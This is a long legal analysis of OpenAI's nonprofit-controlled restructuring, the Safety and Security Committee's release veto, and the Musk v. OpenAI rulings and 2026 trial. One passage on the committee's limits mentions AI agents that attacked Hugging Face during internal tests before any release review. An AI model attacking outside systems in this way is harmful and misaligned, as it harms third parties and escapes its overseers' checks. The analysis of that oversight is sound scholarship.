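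The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the original ruling on 20 January 2026, holding that the challenged terms were at most voidable, not void (Stark, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery on Significant Governance Case*). A stockholder can attack a void term at any time because it never had any effect, but a voidable term stands unless someone challenges it promptly. The pension fund had waited nearly nine years, so the court applied the state's three-year limit by analogy and dismissed the challenge as too late, without deciding whether the terms were proper (Mondaq, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision*).

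The SSC's contract looks safe under this law. Section 122(18) covers it because the nonprofit is a stockholder. The veto concerns only one subject, unlike the one in Moelis, which applied to nearly everything. The safety clause in the certificate also supports the veto. If the court's reasoning applies, stockholders have until about October 2028 to challenge the contract.

Section 122(18) makes such a contract lawful but does not cancel the directors' duties, so a judge could still ask whether the PBC's board acted loyally when it signed or performed the agreement. The contract also has only two parties, and they can agree to weaken it, although they must promptly send California the contract and any material amendment.

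### Who can enforce these duties

Under section 367, stockholders can sue over the PBC's balancing only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. At OpenAI's mid-2026 valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock. Microsoft and the nonprofit easily qualify, but hardly any employee could qualify without organising hundreds of colleagues.

A stock-market listing would make it much easier for stockholders to sue. In a listed company they need to hold only 2 per cent or $2 million of the stock, whichever is less, so OpenAI's threshold would fall by a factor of more than 8,000. Any medium-sized fund could then sue, and most of those that did would presumably complain of too little profit. Directors would have to rely on the safety clause, which was written to protect decisions that put safety ahead of profit.

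Stockholders can also remove directors without going to court, although the nonprofit appoints the replacements. The two published accounts of this power differ on the vote required. Not For Private Gain describes a two-thirds vote that counts the nonprofit's own shares. Fried and Reiter read the certificate as requiring two-thirds of the outside shares, meaning those the nonprofit does not own. Based on the holdings at closing, investors would need about 90 per cent of the outside shares on the first reading and 67 per cent on the second. Even at 67 per cent, Microsoft alone could have blocked the vote.

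The nonprofit has the widest choice of remedies. It can dismiss the PBC's directors, withhold its consent to major transactions, sue on the SSC's contract, or sue as a stockholder over how the directors balance the interests they must consider. A dissenting director of the nonprofit probably could not bring such a suit alone, because Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008) that directors do not have standing to sue on a corporation's behalf just because they are directors. The dissenting director would do best to go to the attorney general.

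An attorney general has to act through the charity's directors, but Not For Private Gain argues that this still gives the state fairly broad power. In principle, the state can act if the nonprofit's directors appoint, or fail to remove, PBC directors who undermine the mission, or if the SSC allows a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. However, the state can only require the nonprofit's board to use powers it has, as Not For Private Gain warned in its May 2025 letter.

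Members of the public cannot enforce either set of duties. Under section 365(b), the PBC's directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. For the nonprofit, the attorney general acts on the public's behalf, as with any charity. Someone injured by a model can sue for the injury, but the judge would have no reason to decide what the mission required.

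### An example: the SSC delays a profitable model

Suppose the PBC finishes a model that it expects to sell well. The SSC decides that nobody has properly tested the model's ability to break into computers, and asks for three more months. Investors object that the delay will reduce the company's value by $20 billion.

The SSC's members are acting for the nonprofit, so they owe their duty to the mission. The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI say that two of them, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, attend the PBC's board only as non-voting observers, so these two have no competing duty. If the nonprofit now holds about 22.6 per cent, its stake would lose roughly $4.5 billion. The nonprofit's directors may accept that loss if they honestly judge that the mission requires it.

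The PBC's directors are not allowed to consider the $20 billion at all, because a decision of the SSC is a safety matter. They can still oppose the delay on mission grounds, for example by arguing that a less careful rival will take the market or that the company needs the revenue to pay for safety research. Sometimes these arguments will be right. But a director who is really thinking about the share price can make them too, and a judge reading the minutes could seldom tell which motive the director had.

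Nine people sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the for-profit company. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that someone who serves on the boards of a parent and its subsidiary owes full loyalty to each, even when that puts them in a difficult position. This causes little difficulty in this example because both duties require the directors to serve the mission. Aligning the duties in this way is the safety clause's main achievement. Fried and Reiter complain that the clause makes directors ignore investors, but that is in effect what it is meant to do.

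A problem would arise if the SSC wanted the delay because the model might put many people out of work. If job losses are not a safety issue, the same nine people must balance investors' interests when they meet as the PBC's board and put the mission first when they meet as the nonprofit's. Directors in that position usually abstain on one side and leave the decision to colleagues without a conflict. Here only Kolter and Christiano could decide for the nonprofit, and the PBC might have no one who could, because all its directors at the recapitalisation were also directors of the nonprofit.

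Each outcome allows a different set of lawsuits:

| What happens | Who could sue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The PBC accepts the delay | Stockholders above the threshold, against the PBC's directors for failing to balance | The safety clause forbids balancing here and protects directors who comply |
| The PBC accepts the delay | Stockholders, against the nonprofit for misusing its control | The nonprofit took nothing from them and lost money alongside them |
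| The PBC accepts the delay | Stockholders, to set aside the SSC's contract | Section 122(18), and the time limit after *Moelis* |
| The PBC releases the model anyway | The nonprofit, for breach of the SSC's contract | Most of its directors would be suing a company that they also direct |
| The SSC gives way to investors | The attorney general, against the nonprofit's directors | The business judgment rule, unless there is proof of a conflict or bad faith |

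The investors' suits look weak as long as the delay is really about safety. A suit by the state also looks weak, because an attorney general would have to show why the SSC changed its mind, and most of the evidence would be in private conversations among people who met in two capacities. The law therefore leaves the SSC largely free to insist on the delay, but also gives it little reason to fear a suit if it drops the delay.

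### How the structure scores on the six factors

In the hospital cases, the courts judged control by six factors. OpenAI does well on the first, the power to appoint and remove directors. As long as the nonprofit keeps even one share of Class N stock, it has a majority of the votes in any election of directors. Neither hospital charity could choose a majority of its venture's board. The overlap between OpenAI's two boards also helps the nonprofit monitor the PBC, because the shared directors receive everything the PBC tells its board. The Redlands nonprofit had almost no means of monitoring its surgery centre. OpenAI says the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance".

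Critics object that the directors are supervising themselves. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the overlap between the boards significantly undermines the power to hire and fire. Not For Private Gain goes further, arguing that if most of the directors are loyal to the PBC, the power mainly protects them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights as a defence against Musk's takeover bid. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the directors' duty to the mission partly solved the problem, because it gives the attorneys general something to enforce.

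The nonprofit's choice of directors also matters. At the hospital the IRS approved, the nonprofit appointed community leaders with no business ties to the hospital. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that Vélez and Vince, the directors added in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY. Not For Private Gain notes that both banks are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that is an OpenAI partner, and that Adam D'Angelo and Altman hold stakes in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the California memorandum. These ties would make it easier for a plaintiff to argue that the business judgment rule should not apply, though they do not show that any director acted disloyally.

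OpenAI's nonprofit has more power to initiate action than the hospitals, which could only block decisions. The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit a release. Outside safety, though, the nonprofit can only veto a list of major transactions or replace the board. If it thought that ChatGPT's prices shut out poor countries, it could not set new ones, although it could have under the 2019 structure.

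Control over managers is the weakest of the six. The nonprofit can dismiss the chief executive only through the PBC's board, and he sits on both boards. The nonprofit also depends on the PBC for staff, models and information. The PBC's chief compliance officer, together with outside lawyers, even provides the yearly training that teaches directors to keep their two roles apart. When a lawyer at the 2026 trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, he answered that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety". He was right that the nonprofit does no research, but this was a strange way for its chairman to describe a body that is supposed to have the final say on safety.

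The fourth factor is whether the governing document ranks purpose above profit. The safety clause does so as firmly as the example the IRS approved. The rest of the certificate does not, which makes it weaker than the 2019 agreements, which put the mission first in everything. This weakness matters more for spreading the benefits, which the safety clause mostly leaves out, than for preventing a catastrophe, which it mostly covers.

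OpenAI's strongest argument is that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can credibly enforce its decisions. St. David's could dissolve its partnership only by ruining itself, and in November 2023 OpenAI's own board found that dismissing the chief executive could lead to a mass departure of staff. Delaying one model for a few weeks is far less damaging, so the SSC can credibly threaten it more than once. But the power to veto a release applies only when someone seeks permission for one, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in internal tests long before that stage. The SSC also oversees development, but it can't act on a problem there until it learns of it. Goldblatt argues more generally that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers", since steady commercial pressure may never lead to a formal review.

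The two delays that Kolter described at trial are better evidence that the SSC uses its power than anything the Redlands nonprofit could show. Nobody resisted them, which may mean that the company respects the committee or that the committee asked for little. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for deciding when a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025. According to Not For Private Gain, in September 2026 it still did not mention the division between nonprofit and PBC or the SSC's power to stop a deployment. Staff who followed the rulebook would not have learned from it who had the final say.

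On this evidence, the nonprofit has real control over whether the company releases a finished model. Its control over how the company builds and tests models is unproven, and it has little control over the ordinary business beyond the power to replace the board.

### Whether the nonprofit has too little power or too much

Most scholars who criticise the structure expect the nonprofit to give in to financial pressure. A chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* argues that governance tools have failed to prevent "amoral drift" at OpenAI and Anthropic, and will keep failing. It puts much of the blame on employees paid in stock, who care more about profit than the mission and whom their company needs to keep. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and finds that all three resolve tensions in favour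 of financial interests, despite their different legal structures, because they need so much capital.

Fried and Reiter have the opposite worry, that investors put in the money but people they did not choose decide how much profit to give up. They found only one earlier company with such an arrangement, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted a board of independent directors with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of their Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed. In 2022 it gave the licensee everything needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed after the attempt to dismiss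 him and several safety-minded researchers left.

They conclude that the recapitalisation did little to reduce this risk. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". Anthropic's investors can, by a large enough majority, dismiss the people who hold the equivalent role at that company, while OpenAI's investors can remove only a third of the PBC's board each year and none of the nonprofit's directors.

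The legal analysis is persuasive, and it is some of the best support for the view that the nonprofit's control is real, because it comes from people who want the nonprofit to have less control. The prediction rests on two episodes, and the paper acknowledges that OpenAI's board may have dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to safety. Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper. The paper's account of 2023 fits the opposing theory just as well, since employees paid in stock and a large investor defeated a board that had every formal power.

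*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025) gives a reason for more optimism. It argues that a shared purpose can partly replace stockholder control, because people who believe in an organisation's aim need less supervision, and that this helps explain why nonprofit businesses have thrived in some industries. The argument is harder to apply to OpenAI because its employees own so much of the company. Their financial interests may be consistent with their purpose for years and then conflict with it over a single release.

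Goldblatt thinks leaders matter more than structure. He compares how two companies responded to demands from the US Department of Defense in February 2026. Anthropic, which has the simpler structure, resisted at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which has the more elaborate one, did not visibly resist. One comparison cannot separate the effect of leadership from that of the companies' other differences, and directors loyal to OpenAI's mission might have thought the demands acceptable. But the comparison does raise the question of whom the nonprofit appoints. The law leaves that choice almost entirely to the existing directors, who choose their own successors.

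Christiano's appointment is the clearest recent sign of how they use that choice. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet judge his own committee this way, because its contract and its reasons for delaying models remain unpublished.

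## The January 2026 ruling on who may sue and whether a gift created a trust

On 15 January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk's main claims against OpenAI could go to trial. She did not decide whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached one, or whether anyone had lied to him. OpenAI had asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, so she had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk. That test is much easier for a plaintiff to meet than the test for an injunction, which she had applied ten months earlier when she called his trust claim a toss-up.

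Her legal conclusions still matter to people other than Musk. Both attorneys general had agreed not to object to the recapitalisation. According to OpenAI's October 2025 motion, California's attorney general had also refused to let Musk sue as a relator, a private person who brings a case in the state's name. If donors cannot sue either, hardly anyone can ask a court to decide whether OpenAI kept its promises.

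OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing to bring the trust claim, and that there was no trust to enforce because he had not given his money for a specific purpose.

### How donors came to have standing

Under the traditional rule, donors no longer own the money they have given to a charity, so they lose nothing of their own if the charity misuses it. Section 391 of the second *Restatement of Trusts* (1959) followed this reasoning. It allowed suits by an attorney general, a co-trustee or a person with a "special interest" in the trust, and expressly excluded the settlor and the settlor's heirs.

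California began to loosen the rule in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), a state Supreme Court case in which three of the college's 26 trustees sued the other 23. The attorney general had looked into the college's plans, decided that they would not harm the public interest, and argued that nobody else could sue. Justice Roger Traynor held that the attorney general had asked the wrong question, because a charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them. He let the three trustees sue, reasoning that an attorney general may never hear of misconduct or may be too busy to act on it, and that trustees are too few and too responsible to burden a charity with too many lawsuits.

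Both sides in Musk's case could quote *Holt*. Traynor wrote that donors who specify a charitable use for their gifts have an interest separate from the public's. But he also repeated an older formula that only someone with a "definite interest in the property" may object: a trustee, a beneficiary, or a person with a reversionary interest (a right to get the property back). Later judges sometimes read the case narrowly. In *Hardman v. Feinstein* (1987), the California Court of Appeal allowed only people with a "special and definite interest", such as trustees, to join the attorney general in enforcing a trust.

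By contrast, the California Court of Appeal let a donor sue in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). L.B. Research had given UCLA's medical school $1 million for a professorship in heart and chest surgery. UCLA signed an agreement to appoint an active researcher and report to L.B. Research every year, with the money going to the medical school in San Francisco if UCLA broke the terms. L.B. Research sued, alleging that UCLA had appointed someone unqualified. UCLA replied that the gift was a charitable trust, which only the attorney general could enforce. Justice Vogel held that the gift was a conditional contract, not a trust, so L.B. Research could sue. Justice Vogel added that the donor would have had standing "in this type of case" even if the gift had created a trust.

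The third *Restatement of Trusts* reversed the position of the second. Section 94, published in 2012, includes the settlor among those who may sue. The change was meant to honour donors' reasonable expectations and improve enforcement. The commentary treats every settlor as having a special interest in the trust, which the *Restatement* acknowledges is a departure from traditional doctrine.

Gonzalez Rogers followed the third *Restatement*. In her order, published by FindLaw, she reasoned that *Holt* had made the second *Restatement* part of California trust law and that California judges now consult the third as the updated version. OpenAI objected that no California court had adopted the change on settlors and that a federal judge must apply state law as it stands. It also cited *Patton v. Sherwood*, a 2007 California appellate decision, for the rule that a settlor with no reversionary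 interest cannot sue, and Musk had disclaimed any such interest. Gonzalez Rogers answered that OpenAI had cited no case requiring California to adopt the new *Restatement* one provision at a time.

Her conclusion fits the reasons Traynor gave. A founder who gave $38 million is easy to identify, knows the charity well, and may notice a breach before any official does. But the precedents are weaker than she suggested. Traynor cited the section of the second *Restatement* that ruled out suits by settlors, so *Holt* is an awkward basis for letting them sue. She described *L.B. Research* as a case in which a donor enforced a charitable trust, although Vogel had held that there was no trust and discussed the possibility of one only as a fallback. She also relied on a 2022 decision about Narcotics Anonymous. According to the law firm Severson, the group that sued in that case was not the settlor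 and lost for lack of standing, so the court did not need to decide what a settlor could do. She did not discuss *Patton*.

OpenAI overstated its case too. It argued that the donor in *L.B. Research* could sue because it would get the gift back if UCLA broke the terms. As Gonzalez Rogers pointed out, the money would have gone to another medical school, so that donor would not have gotten it back either.

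Her second reason for Musk's standing was that he had a special interest in the trust. This mostly repeats the first reason, because it relies on the new commentary about settlors. She added that he had kept a right to advise on how his money was given away and had some evidence that he attached conditions to the money.

### Gifts that passed through other organisations

OpenAI argued that Musk had never given it any cash. His first donations went to YC.org, OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, which could accept tax-deductible gifts for the project before OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later he gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity.

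A donor to a donor-advised fund gives money to a sponsoring charity, takes a tax deduction that year, and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The deduction is available only because the sponsor owns and controls the money from the start. The sponsor usually follows the donor's recommendations but does not have to. In Musk's case, nobody identified an occasion when YC.org or a fund had failed to pass on his money as directed.

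OpenAI relied on a suit by Philip Pinkert, who had opened a donor-advised fund at Schwab Charitable in 2007. Pinkert claimed that excessive fees had left him with less to give away. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing under Article III of the US Constitution, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2021), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Pinkert had no such injury because he "gave up title to and control of his donation" in return for a tax deduction.

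In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), the Ninth Circuit agreed with the lower court's result but reasoned more narrowly. It did not decide what kind of right a donor's power to advise is. It held that Schwab had not interfered with that power, because Schwab had followed Pinkert's advice in the past and Pinkert had accepted the fees when he donated. *The Door to the Courthouse Finally Closed Shut for DAF Donors?* (Woehrle, 2022) still raised the possibility that donors to these funds could no longer sue at all.

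Gonzalez Rogers thought OpenAI had stretched *Pinkert* too far, and distinguished it in three ways:

- Pinkert sued the fund over its fees. Musk sued the charity that received his money, for breaking the terms on which he says he gave it.
- Pinkert had no right to advise on the money that went on fees. Musk had a right to recommend gifts to OpenAI, and he used it.
- The district judge in *Pinkert* had treated a donor who makes a restricted gift, and sues to enforce the restriction, as a different case.

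She added that a ruling for OpenAI would greatly reduce the enforcement of charitable trusts, "contrary to the modern trend".

The first distinction can also support OpenAI, which argued that Musk was one step further from the defendant than Pinkert, who had sued the organisation he donated to. OpenAI said no court had let someone who gave through such a fund, or through a fiscal sponsor, sue the final recipient for breach of trust.

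A more serious difficulty is explaining how Musk's conditions could have applied to the money OpenAI received, since he had to give it to the funds unconditionally. OpenAI argued that he therefore had no power to restrict what the funds gave away, and that there was no evidence the funds had imposed restrictions themselves. On this view, if anyone was a settlor, it was Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org. Gonzalez Rogers called Musk the settlor without explaining how he could create a trust with money he no longer owned. One possible answer is that a fund which pays a charity on a donor's advice also adopts the terms the donor and the charity have agreed. That would be easier to accept with evidence that the fund knew about those terms.

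Apart from cash, Musk gave OpenAI some Tesla cars, along with his time, reputation and contacts. OpenAI replied that the cars had gone to the four employees he named, and that nobody can hold a person's time or contacts in trust.

Gonzalez Rogers also did not spell out what injury Musk had suffered. Musk was not asking for control of the money, and any tax deduction he took was his to keep. His most plausible injury is that OpenAI used his gift for something he had refused to fund. In *Pinkert*, Judge Daniel Bress wrote separately that donors should never have standing over harm to their reputation or self-expression from money they have irrevocably given up. But Bress also noted that nobody had accused Schwab of using false statements to get Pinkert's money. Musk did accuse OpenAI of that. His fraud claim therefore seems safer under Article III than his trust claim, because a person tricked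 into giving money is injured at the moment of giving.

### When a gift is specific enough to create a trust

Under the third *Restatement*, a gift to a charity creates a trust only if the donor gives it for a specific purpose. A general gift does not create a trust because it adds nothing to the duty the charity already has under its certificate.

OpenAI argued that Musk's supposed conditions only repeated its public commitments. If that were enough to create a trust, anyone who gave to a charity because of its mission could claim to have created one. OpenAI's tax returns and audited accounts reported no restricted gifts of this kind. Musk had access to them and did not object. The Internal Revenue Service's instructions define a donor's restriction as more specific than the purposes in the charity's articles.

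Gonzalez Rogers answered with the *Restatement*'s example of a gift "to support medical research", which creates a trust even when the recipient is a research hospital. She thought a gift could also create a trust if it required a nonprofit, open-source organisation to remain nonprofit and open-source. Musk testified that he had attached those two terms, but whether he had was a question for the trial.

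She seems right on the law. A condition that matches a charity's mission matters a great deal, but only once the charity changes course. OpenAI's 2015 certificate committed it to seek to "open source" its technology when applicable, and the 2020 version replaced "open source" with "distribute". The board could make that change for money given to OpenAI's general purposes, but it could not have done so by itself for money given on the condition that the technology be open source.

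The evidence for Musk's two terms is less convincing. "Medical research" describes what a hospital should spend the money on, whereas "remain a nonprofit" describes the recipient's legal form. OpenAI, Inc. is also still a nonprofit, so Musk needed his term to mean something wider, such as a ban on moving the work into a for-profit company, and he had no signed agreement that said so. The open-source term fits the *Restatement*'s example better, though the words "when applicable" in the 2015 certificate suggest the founders expected exceptions. A third of his money was for office rent, which is a specific use, but nobody claimed OpenAI had spent it on anything else.

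Musk also argued that the rule on general gifts applies to members of the public but not to founders. Gonzalez Rogers called the argument "novel, and unsupported" and did not rule on it.

### Why California law applied to a Delaware charity

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal affairs, which saves boards from contradictory rules about their duties. OpenAI used this doctrine to argue that section 5142 of California's Corporations Code did not apply to a Delaware charity. That section lists who may sue over a breach of a charitable trust, including the corporation itself, its members, directors and officers, the attorney general and relators, and anyone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets.

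Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument in a footnote. The doctrine does not apply when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction, and different states' laws can govern a corporation's contracts, torts and transfers of property. OpenAI had its headquarters and main activities in California, built up its charitable assets there, and allegedly breached its duties there.

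This answer is sensible for a dispute about gifts, because what OpenAI promised a donor in San Francisco has little to do with how its board governs itself. It would be less convincing in a suit over how directors vote the Class N stock, which is much closer to an internal affair.

But the judge did not answer OpenAI's further argument, which was based on the wording of the statute. The statute defines "corporation" as one organised under California's nonprofit law, with a few exceptions, and other sections mention out-of-state corporations when they are meant to cover them. OpenAI said no court had ever applied section 5142 to a charity from another state. It was also doubtful that Musk was among those the section allows to sue. The judge relied on his special interest and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest", but the statute requires a contractual one, and he had dropped his contract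 claim in October 2025.

Losing on section 5142 might not have ended Musk's case, because he also claimed standing under the common law, the rules that judges have developed in cases like *Holt*. In *Pinkert*, Schwab had argued that only the people listed in the statute may sue. OpenAI could not easily make the same argument, because if section 5142 does not cover Delaware charities, its list cannot prevent donors from suing them under the common law.

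### Brockman's private notes

For his fraud claim, Musk had to show that OpenAI's leaders knowingly told him something false, and that he reasonably relied on it. In California, a promise counts as a false statement if the person making it does not intend to keep it. The claim therefore turned on what Altman and Brockman intended when they assured Musk in 2017 that they still wanted a nonprofit. Brockman had kept electronic notes during those months, which Musk's side called a diary. They include the following passages, in which a "b-corp" is a for-profit company with a social purpose:

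- In September, during the argument over who would control OpenAI, Brockman called it "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"
- On 6 November, after a discussion with Sutskever, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp". He also wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they were a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie".
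- He predicted that Musk's account of events would correctly be that "we weren't honest with him in the end".
- After a meeting with Musk, he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt".
- A few days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

These notes are damaging because a jury could conclude from them that Brockman knew the assurances were false. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) that the ruling confirmed there was substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances". Gonzalez Rogers wrote only that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive.

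A more innocent reading is that Brockman may have written that he could not say he was committed because he did not want to make a promise he might break. In January 2018, he told Musk only that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, and the for-profit subsidiary was not created until 2019. But Altman and Brockman had given firmer assurances in September 2017, and nothing in the order suggests that either told Musk about the doubts in the notes.

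The notes are less useful for the trust claim. A trust depends on what the giver intended and made known when giving, but Brockman's notes record a recipient's thoughts after most of the money had arrived. The line about stealing the nonprofit helps Musk most because it suggests that Brockman thought Musk had some claim on the nonprofit, though that may have been only a co-founder's moral claim.

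OpenAI also failed to get Musk's other claims thrown out, and Gonzalez Rogers left for trial the dispute over whether he had sued in time.

| Claim | OpenAI's argument | Gonzalez Rogers's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Altman and Brockman expressed feelings, not facts, and mostly after Musk had paid. Musk testified that he already suspected he was being "swindled". | Whether OpenAI would stay a nonprofit could be a matter of fact. The timing affects damages. Musk went on paying after they reassured him. |
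| Constructive fraud, which requires a breach of a special duty to the victim | Without a trust, OpenAI owed Musk no such duty. | The claim survives because the trust claim does. |
| Unjust enrichment, a claim to recover a benefit that it would be unfair to keep | Musk expected no payment for his gifts, and he was already suing for fraud over the same conduct. | An expectation of payment matters when someone provides services, not money. This claim rests on an implied agreement, and the fraud claim on false statements. |

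### The claim that survived against Microsoft

Musk had three claims left against Microsoft in this phase of the case. He lost the claim that Microsoft had interfered with his contract because he was no longer alleging a contract. He lost the unjust enrichment claim because Microsoft had received nothing directly from him. The third claim, that Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of fiduciary duty, went to trial.

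For that claim, Musk had to show that Microsoft actually knew about the specific wrong and gave substantial help. Suspicion is not enough, but a jury may infer knowledge from circumstances. Microsoft disputed only that it knew. The most striking evidence against it was an email from its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman sent Microsoft plans for a commercial venture. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans, and wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

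Notes from an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives record a worry about getting "caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" (presumably OpenAI). According to the notes, Nadella also said Microsoft needed to think through Musk's view of "closed openai". Microsoft answered that nobody had told it of any duty to Musk. OpenAI had stated in each investment agreement that the deal would not break an obligation to anyone else.

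This evidence is enough for a trial but fairly thin. Scott guessed that donors would be unhappy, but that does not show he knew OpenAI had a legal duty to them. The claim also depended on Musk's case against OpenAI, since Microsoft could not have helped with a breach that never happened. Microsoft still had a lot to lose, because California law allows a court to take away the profits of someone who helps with a breach of fiduciary duty. Its 27 per cent share of OpenAI was worth about $135 billion at the company's $500 billion valuation.

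### Which holdings might not survive an appeal

OpenAI and Microsoft had no reason to appeal after the jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026, as Tabios reported. But a party that wins at trial can defend its win on appeal with arguments the trial judge rejected. The Ninth Circuit could therefore consider the January holdings if it heard an appeal by Musk. In the meantime, they do not bind other judges because they come from a federal trial court.

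The holding on intermediaries looks the most vulnerable on appeal because it has no direct precedent and appeal judges must consider Article III standing first, as they did in *Pinkert*. If they rejected the holding, people who give through donor-advised funds could not bring claims like Musk's trust claim in federal courts in California and the other western states. These donors could still try state courts, which Article III does not bind.

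The holding that a settlor may sue is also uncertain, because the Supreme Court of California has never decided the question. The Ninth Circuit could ask it to, and the answer would apply to charities throughout California. The holding on specific purposes is the safest of the three as a statement of law, since it follows the *Restatement*'s example. OpenAI had a better chance of winning that point by persuading a jury that Musk had attached no terms.

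If the holdings stand, donors will have more power over charities in California, and some judges have worried about that. In 2014, the California Court of Appeal refused to let "any disgruntled donor" sue a charity's managers for personal damages, though it left open cases in which false promises had induced the gifts. *A Charitable Catch-22*, a law journal article, describes a conflict between making charities keep to donors' purposes and protecting charities from harassment by minor donors. It also says the attorney general's office has too few resources to make enforcing gifts a priority.

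The requirement of a specific purpose should keep out most harassing suits. People who send money to a charity without discussing terms have made a general gift, and they could not sue under this ruling. OpenAI's other donors gave roughly $95 million between 2016 and 2020, and each would need evidence of terms attached to the gift in order to sue. The foundation that sued UCLA had its terms in a signed agreement, and a similar agreement would have spared Musk most of the argument about what he intended. A charity can also protect itself by stating in writing that it accepts only unconditional gifts, as Schwab Charitable does.

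## The 2026 trial and the deadline for suing

Musk's suit went to trial in the federal court in Oakland on 27 April 2026. A jury of nine heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days of testimony. On 18 May the jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims from the bench. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and no court has ruled on whether the restructuring breached the mission.

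### The claims that reached the jury

In January, Gonzalez Rogers cleared four claims against OpenAI for trial, but the fraud claims did not reach trial. According to Fortune (2026), the remaining claims against OpenAI were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk's claim that Microsoft aided and abetted the breach of trust also remained.

Without the fraud claims, Musk no longer had to prove that Altman and Brockman had deliberately lied to him. But his standing in federal court was safest on the fraud claims, and Brockman's private notes were most useful for proving them. At trial, the notes served mainly to damage Brockman's credibility.

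Shortly before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers split it into two phases and limited the jury to an advisory role, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. She could adopt or reject the jury's view on liability, and she would decide the remedies herself. American judges have traditionally decided claims like these without a jury, because the plaintiff asks the court to order a trustee to give up profits or leave office.

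### What Musk wanted

Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to hand over their wrongful gains to the nonprofit and asked for no money for himself. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts and the for-profit company dismantled, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

News reports differ on how much Musk sought. Michigan Public and Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) put it at up to $150 billion, while SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, gives up to $180 billion. The best-supported figure is $134 billion, because it comes from Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan. He testified in the remedies phase, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). None of these reports explains the higher figures.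 Wazzan attributed up to 75 per cent of OpenAI's value to Musk, and $134 billion is 75 per cent of about $179 billion, so the highest figure may be the total before he applied that percentage.

Even $134 billion is about 3,500 times what Musk gave. The sum is so large because Musk sought disgorgement, which takes away a wrongdoer's profit instead of repaying the victim's loss. Wazzan based his range of 50 to 75 per cent on four things:

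- Musk's share of the money OpenAI had received before he left in 2018
- the stake he would have had in a for-profit company that the founders discussed in 2017
- his current stake in xAI
- his contributions other than money

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to exclude this evidence. Gonzalez Rogers admitted it, reasoning that objections to the choice of factors affected only how much weight it deserved. She added that Musk could not recover the same gains twice. The second and third factors seem the weakest because they measure what Musk might have owned as an investor, and a donor to a charity does not receive shares.

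### The two sides' cases

Musk's lawyers had to show that he gave money for a specific purpose. They produced messages from 2015 in which Altman asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). These messages help Musk because they predate his gifts, unlike the assurances of September 2017. But he was asking to discuss terms, and the messages do not show that the two men agreed on any.

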